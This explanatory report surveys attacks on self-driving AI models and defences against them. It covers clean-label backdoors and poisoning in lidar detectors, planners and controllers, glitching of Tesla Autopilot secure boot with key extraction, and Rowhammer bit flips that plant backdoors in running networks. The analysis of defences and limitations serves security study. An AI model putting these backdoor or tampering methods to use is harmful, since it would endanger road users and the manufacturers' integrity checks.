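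The attack also applies only to SuperNets, and the attacker must know the network's structure and the rules by which the car chooses a subnetwork. The experiments do show that testing one configuration of a network reveals little about the others. The experiments took about 100 hours on university hardware, so an attacker would not need a large company's resources.

### Lidar detectors

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and gives the car a cloud of points. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) tested a clean-label backdoor in networks that detect objects in these clouds. Their trigger is a compact cluster of 250 points, which they added to cars in a few training frames without changing any label. They argue that an attacker could produce the same effect without access to the manufacturer's systems by placing an object where data-collection vehicles drive past.

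The trigger cluster appeared in 16 of 3,260 training frames, or 0.5%. Parsons and Li then put it on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. PointPillars, a standard lidar detector, reported a car instead of the person in 73% of these cases. In another 26% it missed the person without reporting a car, so it correctly detected almost none of the 200 people.

A control experiment makes the result less striking. When Parsons and Li repeated the training and testing with a random cluster of the same size, the detector reported a false car in 42% of cases and missed the person in every case. Shaping the cluster carefully therefore mainly changed the kind of failure. They report no test of the cluster on a detector trained only on clean data, so some of the failures may have come from placing 1,000 extra points on a person (250 points, each copied four times) rather than from the backdoor.

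The attack was weaker on another detector, SECOND, even though the researchers poisoned 10% of the frames and counted false cars up to 5 metres away instead of 3. The shaped cluster produced a false car in 47.5% of cases and the random one in 56.5%. When the researchers counted only confident detections, the shaped cluster did better, at 25.5% against 8%.

The poisoned PointPillars model also performed worse on clean data, where its average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell from 63.6 to 57.5. Parsons and Li attribute the loss to the additional training, because the model trained with the random cluster lost even more. A manufacturer that rejects any release scoring well below its predecessor would have rejected this one. All the tests were digital, with points inserted into recorded drives, and nobody has yet built the object and tried it with a real lidar.

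### Triggers made of traffic

Planning models respond to the movements of other vehicles, so an attacker can use those movements as a trigger without adding anything unusual to the scene. *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (2023) considers a learned driving controller with a backdoor that activates at a particular combination of the car's own speed, the speed of the vehicle in front and the gap between them.

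Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the paths of one or more vehicles over time as the trigger. They specified each manoeuvre in temporal logic, a formal language for stating which events must happen and in what order, and refined the simulated paths until they fitted the specification. They tested six combinations of trigger and harmful action on five driving agents trained on recorded driving, and found the attack effective.

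Their training also included near misses, manoeuvres that resemble the trigger but after which the agent must still drive normally. This makes the backdoor harder to discover by accident, because a tester who tries a similar manoeuvre will see nothing wrong.

Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl* (2026), used the movements of traffic against a simpler part of the car, the controller that carries out the planned path. The team attacked two classical types of controller, and neither is a neural network. One of them, the PID controller, follows a short formula:

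command = K<sub>p</sub> × error + K<sub>i</sub> × accumulated error + K<sub>d</sub> × rate of change of the error.

In adaptive cruise control, the error is the difference between the actual gap to the vehicle ahead and the desired one. A PID controller responds to this error, and engineers only have to choose its three K values. An LQR controller multiplies several measurements, such as the gap and the relative speed, by fixed numbers chosen to keep both the errors and the control effort small. Engineers often tune these controllers using recorded drives, and anyone who can alter the recordings can influence the result, just as with training data. A car could therefore have a backdoor in its controller even if all its neural networks were sound.

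The altered recordings produce a controller that overreacts to disturbances in one particular rhythm, much as a swing goes higher when someone pushes it at the right moments. Otherwise, the controller remains stable and follows traffic normally. To trigger the backdoor in cruise control, the attacker drives ahead and repeatedly speeds up and slows down in that rhythm, with each cycle lasting about 11 seconds in a simulated example. An ordinary car between the attacker and the victim copies the changes in speed, and the victim runs into that car while the attacker drives on. For lane keeping, the trigger is a series of patches at regular intervals on the road, which disturb the car's estimate of its position in the lane.

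| Test | Where | With the backdoor | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, attacker accelerates and brakes at up to 3 m/s² | CARLA driving simulator | Crashes in 33% of runs (PID) and 78% (LQR) | No crashes |
| Cruise control, 3.5 to 5 m/s² | CARLA driving simulator | Crashes in 100% of runs (both types) | No crashes |
| Lane keeping | CARLA driving simulator | 62% of the car's width over the line (PID) and 43% (LQR) | Car stays in lane |
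| Cruise control with small robot cars | Laboratory | Crashes in 50% of runs with the smallest speed change and 100% with larger ones | No crashes |

The simulated cars drove at 72 to 104 km/h, whereas the robots moved at 1 metre per second, with the attacker directly in front of the victim. Nobody has tested the lane-keeping attack physically. The researchers also assumed that the victim's car had no extra protection, such as software that recognises abnormal sensor readings. The crash rates therefore apply to the controller alone, and a complete car might crash less often.

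The attacker does not need to drive very precisely. Moderate random errors in the simulated manoeuvre did not change the number of crashes, and about 60% of the crashes still happened with larger errors.

If the controller is a neural network, the more familiar kind of backdoor becomes possible. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) investigates this for a mobile robot that steers by turning its wheels at different speeds.

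### Finding and removing backdoors

Trigger search is the most direct way to look for a backdoor in a finished classifier. For each possible answer, software looks for the smallest change that would make the model give that answer to every image. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, the tester has reason to suspect a backdoor. Oygenblik and colleagues expect trigger search to expose an ordinary backdoor in a SuperNet, because the backdoor will be present in whichever subnetwork the tester picks. To find a VillainNet backdoor, the tester also has to pick a subnetwork that has it.

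Trigger search is harder to apply to a lidar detector because the detector returns a varying number of boxes instead of a single answer. Parsons and Li did not try it for this reason, so it is unknown whether someone could adapt it to find Mirage.

When the trigger is a manoeuvre, testers have to search over several seconds of driving. Burbano and colleagues tried Acero, a program that looks for dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles. They ran it 30 times on each controller, for a total of more than 15 hours per controller, and it found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller. At every step Acero chooses the action that brings the cars closest to a collision, but the attack requires letting the gap grow before closing it quickly. A program that planned further ahead might find the attack, though the team did not test one.

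Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They can filter out training examples that cause unusual activity inside the network, or prune neurons that stay inactive on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Some training methods identify suspicious examples by how quickly the network learns them. Parsons and Li tested none of these defences, but they expect Mirage to withstand them all, partly because its labels are correct and its trigger occupies only a small part of a busy scene. Their reasoning is plausible for filtering but less so for pruning, which does not use labels to find inactive neurons.

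Retraining from scratch would remove a backdoor if the manufacturer had clean data and a trustworthy training program. A new model trained on the same doctored examples would probably learn the backdoor again, so the manufacturer needs to know which data to leave out, and clean-label attacks make that difficult.

Another option is for the car to delete suspicious clusters of lidar points before they reach the detector. But distant pedestrians and cyclists produce only a few points, so an aggressive filter could cause the detector to miss them. Searching the training data for unusually bright reflections has a similar drawback, because ordinary traffic signs produce them too.

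The evidence is better for classical controllers. Burbano and colleagues tested regularisation, which penalises large values during tuning so that the controller reacts less sharply. They measured the strongest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency, where 1 means the disturbance neither grows nor shrinks. The table converts their decibel figures into multiples.

| Backdoored controller | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
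|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Regularisation made no difference to the LQR cruise controller, which had the strongest backdoor. In LQR tuning, the penalty applies to intermediate quantities rather than the final control values, so a sharp response at one frequency can remain.

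The team therefore developed a second defence for LQR, which chooses a controller whose amplification stays below a set limit for every alteration of the data up to a given size. This defence kept the cruise controller's response close to that of a clean one, and in several simulations the attacker could not cause crashes. The guarantee depends on the engineers' estimate of how much an attacker could change the recordings, and the method has not been extended to neural networks.

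A theoretical paper in the US National Science Foundation's public repository proves that some learning problems can't be backdoored. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, developers can detect a backdoor in the training set through adversarial training, which means training the network on deliberately altered inputs. But a carmaker would first have to show that its data and network meet those assumptions.

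### How vulnerable public models spread

A carmaker or supplier that starts from a public model inherits its flaws. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced what happened to 16,977 models after a security database flagged them as unsafe. The models were on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the models' names and followed the models into software packages, retrained versions and online applications.

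Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in code from 5,040 projects. Projects that used these models had produced 185 software packages, most ready to install on a server. Developers had retrained 136 of the models to make 419 new ones, and 1,239 online applications referred to at least one flagged model.

The study did not examine cars, and these figures cover more than backdoors. The database also flags models that contain unsafe operations and files that can run hidden programs when loaded. A mention in code does not prove that anyone runs the model, and the model with the most mentions exists only for software testing.

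One of the flagged models, however, is of a kind that vehicle developers use. YOLO11, which detects objects in images, had more than 54,000 downloads and 100 models derived directly from it, more than any other flagged model in the study. The flag does not mean that YOLO11 has a backdoor, but the model's popularity shows how widely a problem in one public detector could spread.

Nguyen and colleagues also analysed how developers load these models in 1,156 program files from 817 projects. In the recurring patterns, they found no check of where a model came from and no attempt to make it safe. Some developers had explicitly allowed the downloaded model to run its own code. With a provenance record, a carmaker would at least know which public model its supplier had started from, and therefore which security warnings to look up.

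Such warnings may not carry over to retrained versions of a model. The study traced 24 models derived from a popular text classifier, which the database had flagged because its file could run hidden code. Only four had switched to a safer file format, and the security scanners had not checked most of the others.

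## How does the driving computer protect its stored model, and how has that protection been broken?

A driving computer protects its stored model mainly by refusing to start software that the manufacturer has not signed. Some computers also encrypt the weights, keep secret keys in special circuits, or report to the manufacturer what they are running. A team from the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) bypassed the start-up checks of Tesla's Autopilot computer, which runs the company's driver-assistance models. The team's account shows how much the other protections still achieve once those checks fail.

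### Secure boot

When the power comes on, the main chip first runs the boot ROM, a short program that its maker built into the silicon. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security*, a guide to its vehicle computers, describes this program and a set of fuses as the root of trust, on which every later check depends. The fuses are tiny switches that a manufacturer can set only once.

Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, the TU Berlin team's slides, trace the start-up of Hardware 4, the Autopilot computer that Tesla introduced in 2023:

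1. The boot ROM reads Tesla's root certificate, which contains a public key, from an ordinary memory chip. It computes the certificate's hash and compares it with a hash fixed in the processor.
2. If the two match, the root certificate verifies a second certificate, which verifies a third, which verifies the signature on the first loader. A loader is a small program that starts other programs.
3. The first loader verifies a second loader.
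4. The second loader verifies the software for a safety processor and for the main processors, which then start the Linux operating system.

Only the root certificate's short hash has to be in the chip. Tesla can keep the certificate itself in memory that anyone with the board can rewrite, because a different certificate would have a different hash.

The chain protects the model only if it continues past the operating system. Linux, or the program that loads the model, has to check the model's signature or compare its hash with a signed list. If the car compiles the network itself at first launch, as it does with the VAD software, the compiled network has no signature from the manufacturer, so the car would need another way to verify it at the next start.

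According to NVIDIA, a manufacturer has to enable secure boot in the factory and can't switch it on later by over-the-air update. A car that leaves the factory without it can therefore get it only if someone replaces the computer.

### Hardware key storage

Checking a signature takes only a public key, but a car also needs secret keys, for example to decrypt files or prove its identity to a server. If the secret keys are stored in ordinary memory, anyone who gains control of the software can copy them and use them elsewhere.

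Tesla's chip has a separate cryptographic engine with key slots. Software can use the engine to encrypt data with the key in a slot but can't read the key, so an intruder can use it only while they control the computer. The engine loads the chip's most important key straight into a slot. Kühnapfel and colleagues found that other secrets pass through the security processor's memory first. This difference determined which keys they could later recover.

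### Encrypted weights

Tesla also encrypts the weights before the car downloads them. The car requests the weight key from Tesla's servers, which encrypt it for that particular board and sign the message. The board's safety processor checks the signature and decrypts the key, and the security processor encrypts it again with its own key before storing it. When the car needs the model, it loads the encrypted weights into the neural processor's protected memory and decrypts them there, and the decrypted weights never leave that memory.

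This makes the model harder for a competitor to copy. It also makes attacks harder to design, since someone who can read the weights can search for stickers or other inputs that fool the network. But CCC, the German hacker association that hosted an earlier talk by the team, notes that the computer's security also prevents third parties from getting camera recordings that could help them investigate crashes.

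Encryption hides a file's contents but does not by itself reveal whether the file has been altered. Suppose one weight is 12, or 01100 in binary, and the secret key is 10110. The computer encrypts the weight by flipping each digit where the key has a 1, and stores 11010. An attacker then changes the first stored digit, which gives 01010. When the computer decrypts this by flipping the same positions again, it gets 11100, or 28, so the attacker has more than doubled the weight without knowing the key or being able to read the weight.

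Real ciphers are much more complicated, but some common ways of using them share this weakness. Encryption doesn't stop substitution either, because an old model encrypted with the same key will still decrypt correctly. An attacker who has the key can also encrypt their own model. A signature on the weights would prevent all of this except the reuse of an old model. Preventing that also requires a version check. Tesla signs the message that delivers the weight key, but the decryption steps Kühnapfel and colleagues describe include no signature check on the weights themselves, though Tesla may perform one elsewhere.

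### Remote attestation

Secure boot checks software inside the car, and the manufacturer doesn't see the result. With remote attestation, the computer records a hash of each piece of software as it starts, signs the list with a key held in hardware, and sends it to a server. The server includes a fresh random number in each request, so the car can't reuse an old report. If the list includes the model's hash, the manufacturer can find a car that is running the wrong model, even if that model is an old version with a valid signature.

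Tesla's board key identifies the board to Tesla's servers but doesn't show what software the board is running. Quantum Computing Report's *Infineon Integrates Certified OPTIGA TPM into NVIDIA Jetson Thor* describes a separate security chip that provides attestation for fleets of robots, and a carmaker could use the same approach.

Attestation still depends on the first steps of start-up. A separate chip can keep the signing key safe, but it signs whatever hashes the main processor sends. An attacker who takes over the main processor before measuring begins can send the hashes of the genuine software.

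### The attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer

Fault injection means disturbing a chip at a chosen moment to cause an error that helps the attacker, such as skipping a check during start-up. MITRE's *TID-105*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, says the attack requires physical access and usually a lot of trial and error. In voltage glitching, the simplest form, the attacker briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage.

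The TU Berlin researchers first attacked Hardware 3, the previous Autopilot computer, and presented the results in December 2023. They bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. Getting the voltage drop right took several months, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024). Keysight considers the method basic and expects that any professional hardware security laboratory could repeat it. The company sells equipment for such tests, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious, but the low price of the researchers' tools supports its view.

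The team then used much the same attack on Hardware 4. They replaced Tesla's root certificate with their own and disturbed the chip as it compared the hashes. When the fault worked, the chip accepted the false certificate and checked every later signature against it, so the team didn't have to break any signatures.

On one chip, they succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about once in 206. They made about 33 attempts a second, so the average wait was

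206 / 33.4 ≈ 6 seconds.

If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would succeed within about 18 seconds 95% of the time. The low success rate therefore offers almost no protection once someone has prepared the board. The rate might differ on another chip, and the figures don't include the work of modifying the board and finding the right settings.

Kühnapfel and colleagues found no new protection against faults in Hardware 4. Tesla introduced Hardware 4 before the talk on Hardware 3, so the company could hardly have designed it to resist that attack. But voltage glitching was already well known, and in 2021 another group, mostly from TU Berlin, had published an attack on a chip from older Autopilot computers.

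Other carmakers have similar problems. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) used electromagnetic pulses to run their own code on Volkswagen and BMW gateway computers, which connect a car's internal networks. The researchers did not have to modify the hardware.

### What the team gained, and what it did not show

The successful attack gave the researchers root access, or full control of the operating system. On Hardware 3, it had already let them extract Tesla's code and users' data, including video, although encryption protected some of the data. On Hardware 4, the results for the keys were mixed.

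| Key | Purpose | Recovered? | Consequence for other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the board to Tesla's servers | Yes | None directly, because the key belongs to one board |
| Storage key | Encrypts the computer's storage | Uncertain; the slides mark it with a question mark | None directly, because each board makes its own from a random number |
| Weight key | Decrypts the model's weights | Yes | Their weights become readable if they use the same key |
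| Chip's root key and internal encryption and authentication keys | Protect other keys and produce new ones | No; they appear to be safe | None from this attack |
| Tesla's private signing keys | Approve software | No; the car needs only the public keys | None from this attack |

The weight key was vulnerable because the safety processor decrypted it and then kept it in memory. The chip's own keys stayed in the cryptographic engine, where root access did not expose them. Kühnapfel and colleagues therefore recommend using key slots wherever possible.

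Nobody has publicly demonstrated an altered driving model running on this computer, though it doesn't look impossible. Someone with root access and the weight key would have a good starting point, but would still have to work out Tesla's file format, produce a network that drives plausibly, and get the neural processor to accept it. The board also carries two of the main chips, and the attacker might have to change the software on both.

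Making the change last would also be difficult. The boot ROM compares the hashes every time the computer starts, so it would reject the false certificate at the next start unless someone caused the fault again. An attacker would probably have to leave a small device wired to the board, which a technician could find, or else exploit a second weakness later in the start-up.

### The earlier attack on an NVIDIA chip

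Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues had already examined the Tegra X2 in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021). This NVIDIA chip is used in older Tesla Autopilot computers and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. They tested it in a developer's kit rather than a car.

The boot ROM contained a hidden loader that NVIDIA used for testing. It ran any code it received, without checking a signature, and fuses disabled it in chips sold to customers. A voltage fault during the fuse check switched the loader back on. An automatic search took about eight hours to produce the first successes. Once the researchers knew the timing, they could repeat the fault in under ten seconds, and usually in under two.

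The fault gave the researchers the highest privileges on the chip. They copied the whole boot ROM and recovered the keys for decrypting the next loader. They noted that a device hidden in the product could repeat the fault at every start, as one had already done in a games console. They warned that an attacker could change how a self-driving car reacts to people, but they did not test this.

In December 2025 Katze's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* described an attack developed from such a copy. Katze wanted to revive headsets that became nearly useless when their maker shut down its activation servers. After using a fault to copy the boot ROM from a developer's kit, Katze found a programming error in its USB recovery mode. The error affects every Tegra X2, and the attack also works on Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers.

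An attacker now needs a USB connection to the chip and Katze's method, but no longer has to cause a fault. NVIDIA can't fix the error with an update because the boot ROM is part of the silicon. According to Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026), the chip dates from 2016 and is out of production, and later versions fix the most serious flaws. Cars with the X2 chip will keep the flaw until their owners scrap them or replace the computer.

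### What chipmakers have changed

NVIDIA reproduced the 2021 attack and told Bittner and colleagues that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures, but it didn't give them test results. For boards that use the old chip, it suggested covering the power connections with tough resin or metal shields, which slows an attacker but doesn't remove the weakness.

A chip can also detect sudden voltage drops and shut down, or check each important decision twice so that one fault is not enough to change the outcome. NVIDIA has patented a circuit in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor one another. Bittner and colleagues found most of the known software defences in leaked code for a revised version of the Tegra X1, the chip before the X2, but the X2 lacked them. NVIDIA therefore knew how to make such attacks harder but had not done so in every product.

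NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Boot Flow* describes a more recent design in which a separate security controller holds the keys, handles checking and decryption for the boot ROM, and audits the next loader. Another protected processor runs vehicle functions such as camera security, with requirements taken from the automotive standard SAE J3101. The separate controller should give an attacker more to defeat, but the document includes no fault-test results.

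In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) argue that a carmaker should not accept that a supplier's product resists an attack just because the supplier has described a countermeasure. They cite processors in which two cores run the same instructions and compare results. These processors had the highest automotive safety certification, yet earlier researchers had shown that they were susceptible to deliberately induced faults. In 2026, SAE published J3101-4, a further part of its standard, which lists defences against faults and against attacks that infer secrets from a chip's power use.

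The chain of start-up checks can also fail after the hardware has completed its part. In 2026 NIST's *CVE-2026-24154* recorded a flaw in the Linux start-up software for NVIDIA's Jetson modules, including Thor. An attacker with physical access could insert commands during start-up to bypass secure boot, according to ONEKEY's *Security Advisory*. Jetson modules go mainly into robots and industrial machines, and neither notice reports the flaw in a car computer. The flaw is in software that NVIDIA can update, unlike an error in the boot ROM.

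NVIDIA's hypervisor for the DRIVE AGX Orin car computer limits what an intruder can reach after start-up. It keeps several operating systems on one computer apart, so a break-in to one need not expose the model in another. A Dutch laboratory finished a security evaluation of the hypervisor in February 2026, according to the certification database sec-certs. The hypervisor offers little protection if an attacker already controls start-up and can replace it.

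### When one opened computer endangers a fleet

All these attacks require having the computer in hand, or at least connecting a cable to it. Breier and Hou note that a stranger who has a car for minutes or hours can rarely remove a computer and put it back unnoticed. Owners don't have this problem, and the trade in devices that unlock Tesla's self-driving software shows that some will pay to change their own cars. An analyst can also buy the same computer from a parts dealer and study it for months. Other cars are then at risk if they share a secret with that computer, or if something the analyst learns from it also works on them.

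Extracting a secret that many cars share does the most direct damage. Breier and Hou cite a 2016 attack on the remote keys of one group of carmakers. Researchers used standard programming tools to read master keys from one car computer. They could then clone an owner's remote control after intercepting a single signal from it, even for cars they had never touched.

The Tegra X2 may have had a similar weakness. A patent and some published code suggest that its boot ROM has room for 63 keys, one for each manufacturer that buys the chip. Each key would protect the secrets that the manufacturer loads into its chips at the factory. Every chip would contain the same keys, and nobody could replace them later.

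Kühnapfel and colleagues don't say whether all Teslas running the same AI model use the same weight key. A shared key would let Tesla send one encrypted file to the whole fleet, and encrypting that key separately for each board would be consistent with this. If Tesla does use a shared key, an attacker who opened one computer could read the fleet's model. To change the model in other cars, the attacker would still have to get a new file into each of them and past whatever checks they make.

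Even if every car has its own keys, software extracted from one computer may contain a programming error that an attacker can exploit in all the others, as Katze's work showed for the Tegra X2. That attack still needs a cable to each car, but one that exploits an error in the software handling the car's radio connection might not. An attacker could also use the board key to pose as a genuine car while looking for weaknesses in the manufacturer's servers. There is no report that anyone has used the TU Berlin results in this way.

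Breier and Hou looked at ten published attacks on automotive components. Eight extracted firmware or a secret shared by many units, or defeated a check that other protections depended on. They chose the cases themselves, and all ten attacks succeeded, so such results may be much less common among all attempts.

Carmakers can limit the damage by giving each car its own secret keys, or by designing the system so the car needs none. In a worked example, Breier and Hou consider a gateway whose diagnostic password is the same in every car of its type. They replace the password with certificates rather than protecting it better, so the gateway holds only a public key and an attacker who opens it finds no secret that works on another car.

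## Can a model be altered in memory while it runs?

A model can change after it has passed every check at start-up. To run a network, the driving computer copies the network's weights from permanent storage into working memory. Secure boot and signature checks examine the stored file before or during the copying. If a bit in the working copy flips afterwards, the stored file still has the right hash, but the network calculates with an altered weight.

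A change made in memory disappears when the computer next loads the model file. An auditor who reloads a model to inspect it will therefore find a clean copy, as Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBBIN*. An investigator who examined a car's computer after a crash would probably also find the approved model, because working memory loses its contents without power.

Researchers have altered running models in memory on desktop computers and workstation graphics cards. None of the experiments described here used a vehicle's computer.

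### How one row of memory disturbs the next

Working memory, or DRAM, stores each bit in a cell, as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer must refresh every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4 desktop memory. The cells form rows, and opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows so often that a neighbouring cell loses its charge before the next refresh and its bit flips. The program reads only memory it is allowed to read, but the flipped bit can be in another program's data.

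As manufacturers have packed cells more tightly, the number of openings needed has fallen. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite tests that put the minimum at 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power memory common in phones and embedded computers. A section of memory can open a new row about every 45 nanoseconds, so the most a program could manage between two refreshes is

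0.064 / 0.000000045 ≈ 1.4 million openings,

or about 140 times what the weakest DDR4 cells need.

Memory makers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip tracks which rows programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers have defeated this protection by also opening many decoy rows.

An attacker can flip bits only in memory cells that are weak enough, and the positions of these cells differ from chip to chip. The attacker has to test the memory to find a weak cell, then get the operating system to place the right part of the model there.

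### What a flipped bit does to a weight

The damage depends on how the computer stores the number and which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction:

value = (−1)<sup>sign</sup> × 2<sup>exponent − 127</sup> × (1 + fraction).

For a weight of 0.75, the sign bit is 0, the exponent is 126 (01111110 in binary) and the fraction is 0.5, which gives 2<sup>−1</sup> × 1.5. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes

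2<sup>127</sup> × 1.5 ≈ 2.55 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

A number that large outweighs everything else in the calculation. Other flips have much less effect. Flipping the lowest exponent bit gives 1.5, and flipping the second bit of the fraction gives 0.875.

Many compressed models store their weights as signed 8-bit whole numbers instead, as METEOR does on NVIDIA's in-car chip. In this format the top bit counts as −128 and the others count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. The network multiplies the whole number by a scale, so with a scale of 0.01 the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. That is a large error, but no single flip can change the whole number by more than 128, so researchers have regarded storing weights this way, called quantisation, as a protection against random flips.

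### Planting a backdoor in a running model

A moderate change to one weight can be enough for a backdoor. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, a method that avoids enormous weight values because they would wreck the model. OneFlip searches the network's last layer for a weight that hardly matters in normal use and that flipping one bit would increase moderately, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. It then computes a faint image pattern that greatly increases the input to that weight.

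In the team's illustration, the pattern raises the input to the altered weight from 0.1 to 10. On an ordinary image, that weight adds 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 to the score of the attacker's chosen answer, up from 0.075 before the flip. With the pattern, it adds 10 × 1.5 = 15, enough for that answer to outscore the others.

Across four image datasets, the attack succeeded on average 99.6% of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. On German traffic signs it succeeded on 99.35% of images. The pattern alone produced the attacker's answer on 4.6% of signs and the flip alone on 3.3%, so the attack needs both. The signs were digital images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the results give little evidence of how well the pattern would work when printed, seen from a distance or viewed in changing light.

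Li and colleagues tested two Intel desktop computers, one with DDR3 memory and one with DDR4, and found 22,918 weak cells, which could still flip after a restart. They assume the attacker knows all the weights and can run a program on the same machine. The software they released for checking their work reproduces the choice of weight and pattern but leaves out the memory attack. In its example, one flip multiplies a weight by 16, from about 0.107 to 1.707, and accuracy falls only from 86.43% to 86.40%.

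SoleFlip, the method in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025), does the same to quantised models. It succeeded 98.9% of the time on average, with an average accuracy loss of 0.0%. The paper's supplement also reports 22,918 weak cells on two machines, with the same number flipping in each direction as in the OneFlip study. The two papers probably rely on the same memory test, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence that the flips are easy to produce.

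Roy and colleagues got worse results when they tried OneFlip on three DDR4 modules in another desktop. Hammering also flipped bits that the attacker had not chosen. With one small network, OneFlip's success rate fell to 83% on one module and 67% on another, while ordinary accuracy fell from 90% to 78% and 64%, respectively.

Their own method, ROBBIN, maps all the bit flips that a particular memory module produces and places the model so that the unintended flips help the attack. It succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules, with both 8-bit and 32-bit weights, and kept accuracy above 83%. These success rates overstate what the flips contribute, because the trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the image, already produced the attacker's answer on the unaltered small network in 62% of cases with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. The attack lowered this network's accuracy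 by about five points, which might well be enough to fail a release test, but the flips happen after release.

### Breaking a model without knowing its weights

A carmaker can encrypt its model's weights, as Tesla does, to keep an attacker from choosing the best bit to flip. Encryption helps less against an attacker who only wants the model to fail.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, attacked the compiled program that runs a neural network instead of the network's weights. Flipping a bit in the program's instructions can make the computer carry out the wrong operation. Across 16 compiled networks, the team found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits each. Many were in the same place in programs with the same structure but different weights, so an attacker can search for them in a copy they build themselves. On DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 flips reduced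 a network to random guessing, and 71% of the attacks needed only one.

Defences that check only the weights miss such changes. But these programs ran on ordinary processors, whereas NVIDIA's compiler produces routines for a graphics chip, so a car could have quite a different number of vulnerable bits.

The newest attack aims at numbers that quantisation leaves large. A layer of a network adds constants called biases to its results, and an 8-bit model usually keeps them as 32-bit numbers. With a scale of 0.001, flipping bit 20 of a bias (counting from 0) changes it by

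0.001 × 2<sup>20</sup> ≈ 1,049,

while the worst flip in an 8-bit weight with the same scale changes it by 0.128. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, call their attack CoarseHammer. It accepts a flip in any bit of these larger numbers, so the attacker has to know the network's structure but none of its values.

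When the team assumed that every chosen bit would flip, CoarseHammer reduced each of ten models to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs. They then carried out the whole attack on an Intel desktop, where the typical accuracy of one image classifier fell from 96% to 22%. A small network that decides whether a picture contains a person fell from 85% to 53%, close to the 50% that guessing would score.

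A car's other software has a better chance of noticing this than a backdoor, because the model goes wrong on ordinary scenes.

### Graphics memory

Driving networks often run on graphics chips, so attacks on graphics memory are more relevant to cars. In the GPUHammer experiments, Lin and colleagues hammered four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card for 30 hours each and produced eight bit flips. Two of the four flips they tried on models hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, and either one could cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.5%. They found no flip that seriously damaged a 32-bit model, and no flips at all on an NVIDIA A100 or RTX 3080.

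They had switched off error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards, one check byte for every 16 bytes of data is thought to let the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect two. Error correction takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA advised customers to switch it on, including on its Jetson embedded computers, according to Slashdot's *NVIDIA Warns Its High-End GPUs May Be Vulnerable to Rowhammer Attacks*.

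About a year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, defeated that defence in *GPUThor* by opening the important rows much more often than the decoys. On four workstation cards they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer study.

With so many flips, the team found 387 cases of two flips within the same 16 bytes and two cases of three. A triple flip can cause the hardware to "correct" the wrong bit without reporting an error. With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable double error about once an hour, and each one disabled the card until it was reset. The card took about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting such an error, during which programs could use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues exploited these errors to take full control of the computer. They planned to publish their code on 15 November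 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

An attacker can do more by controlling the computer than by altering one weight. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how bit flips in the tables that govern access to graphics memory let a program read and write all of that memory. Someone with that access could overwrite the whole model without looking for a vulnerable weight.

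### Could this happen in a car?

SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* says in its headline that the attack could make vehicles crash. An attacker would first have to get a program onto the driving computer, and all the experiments start with the program already there. Running outsiders' programs is normal in a data centre that rents machines to many customers, but in a car the manufacturer chooses the software. An intruder with full control of the driving computer, like the TU Berlin team, usually has easier ways to change a model than Rowhammer.

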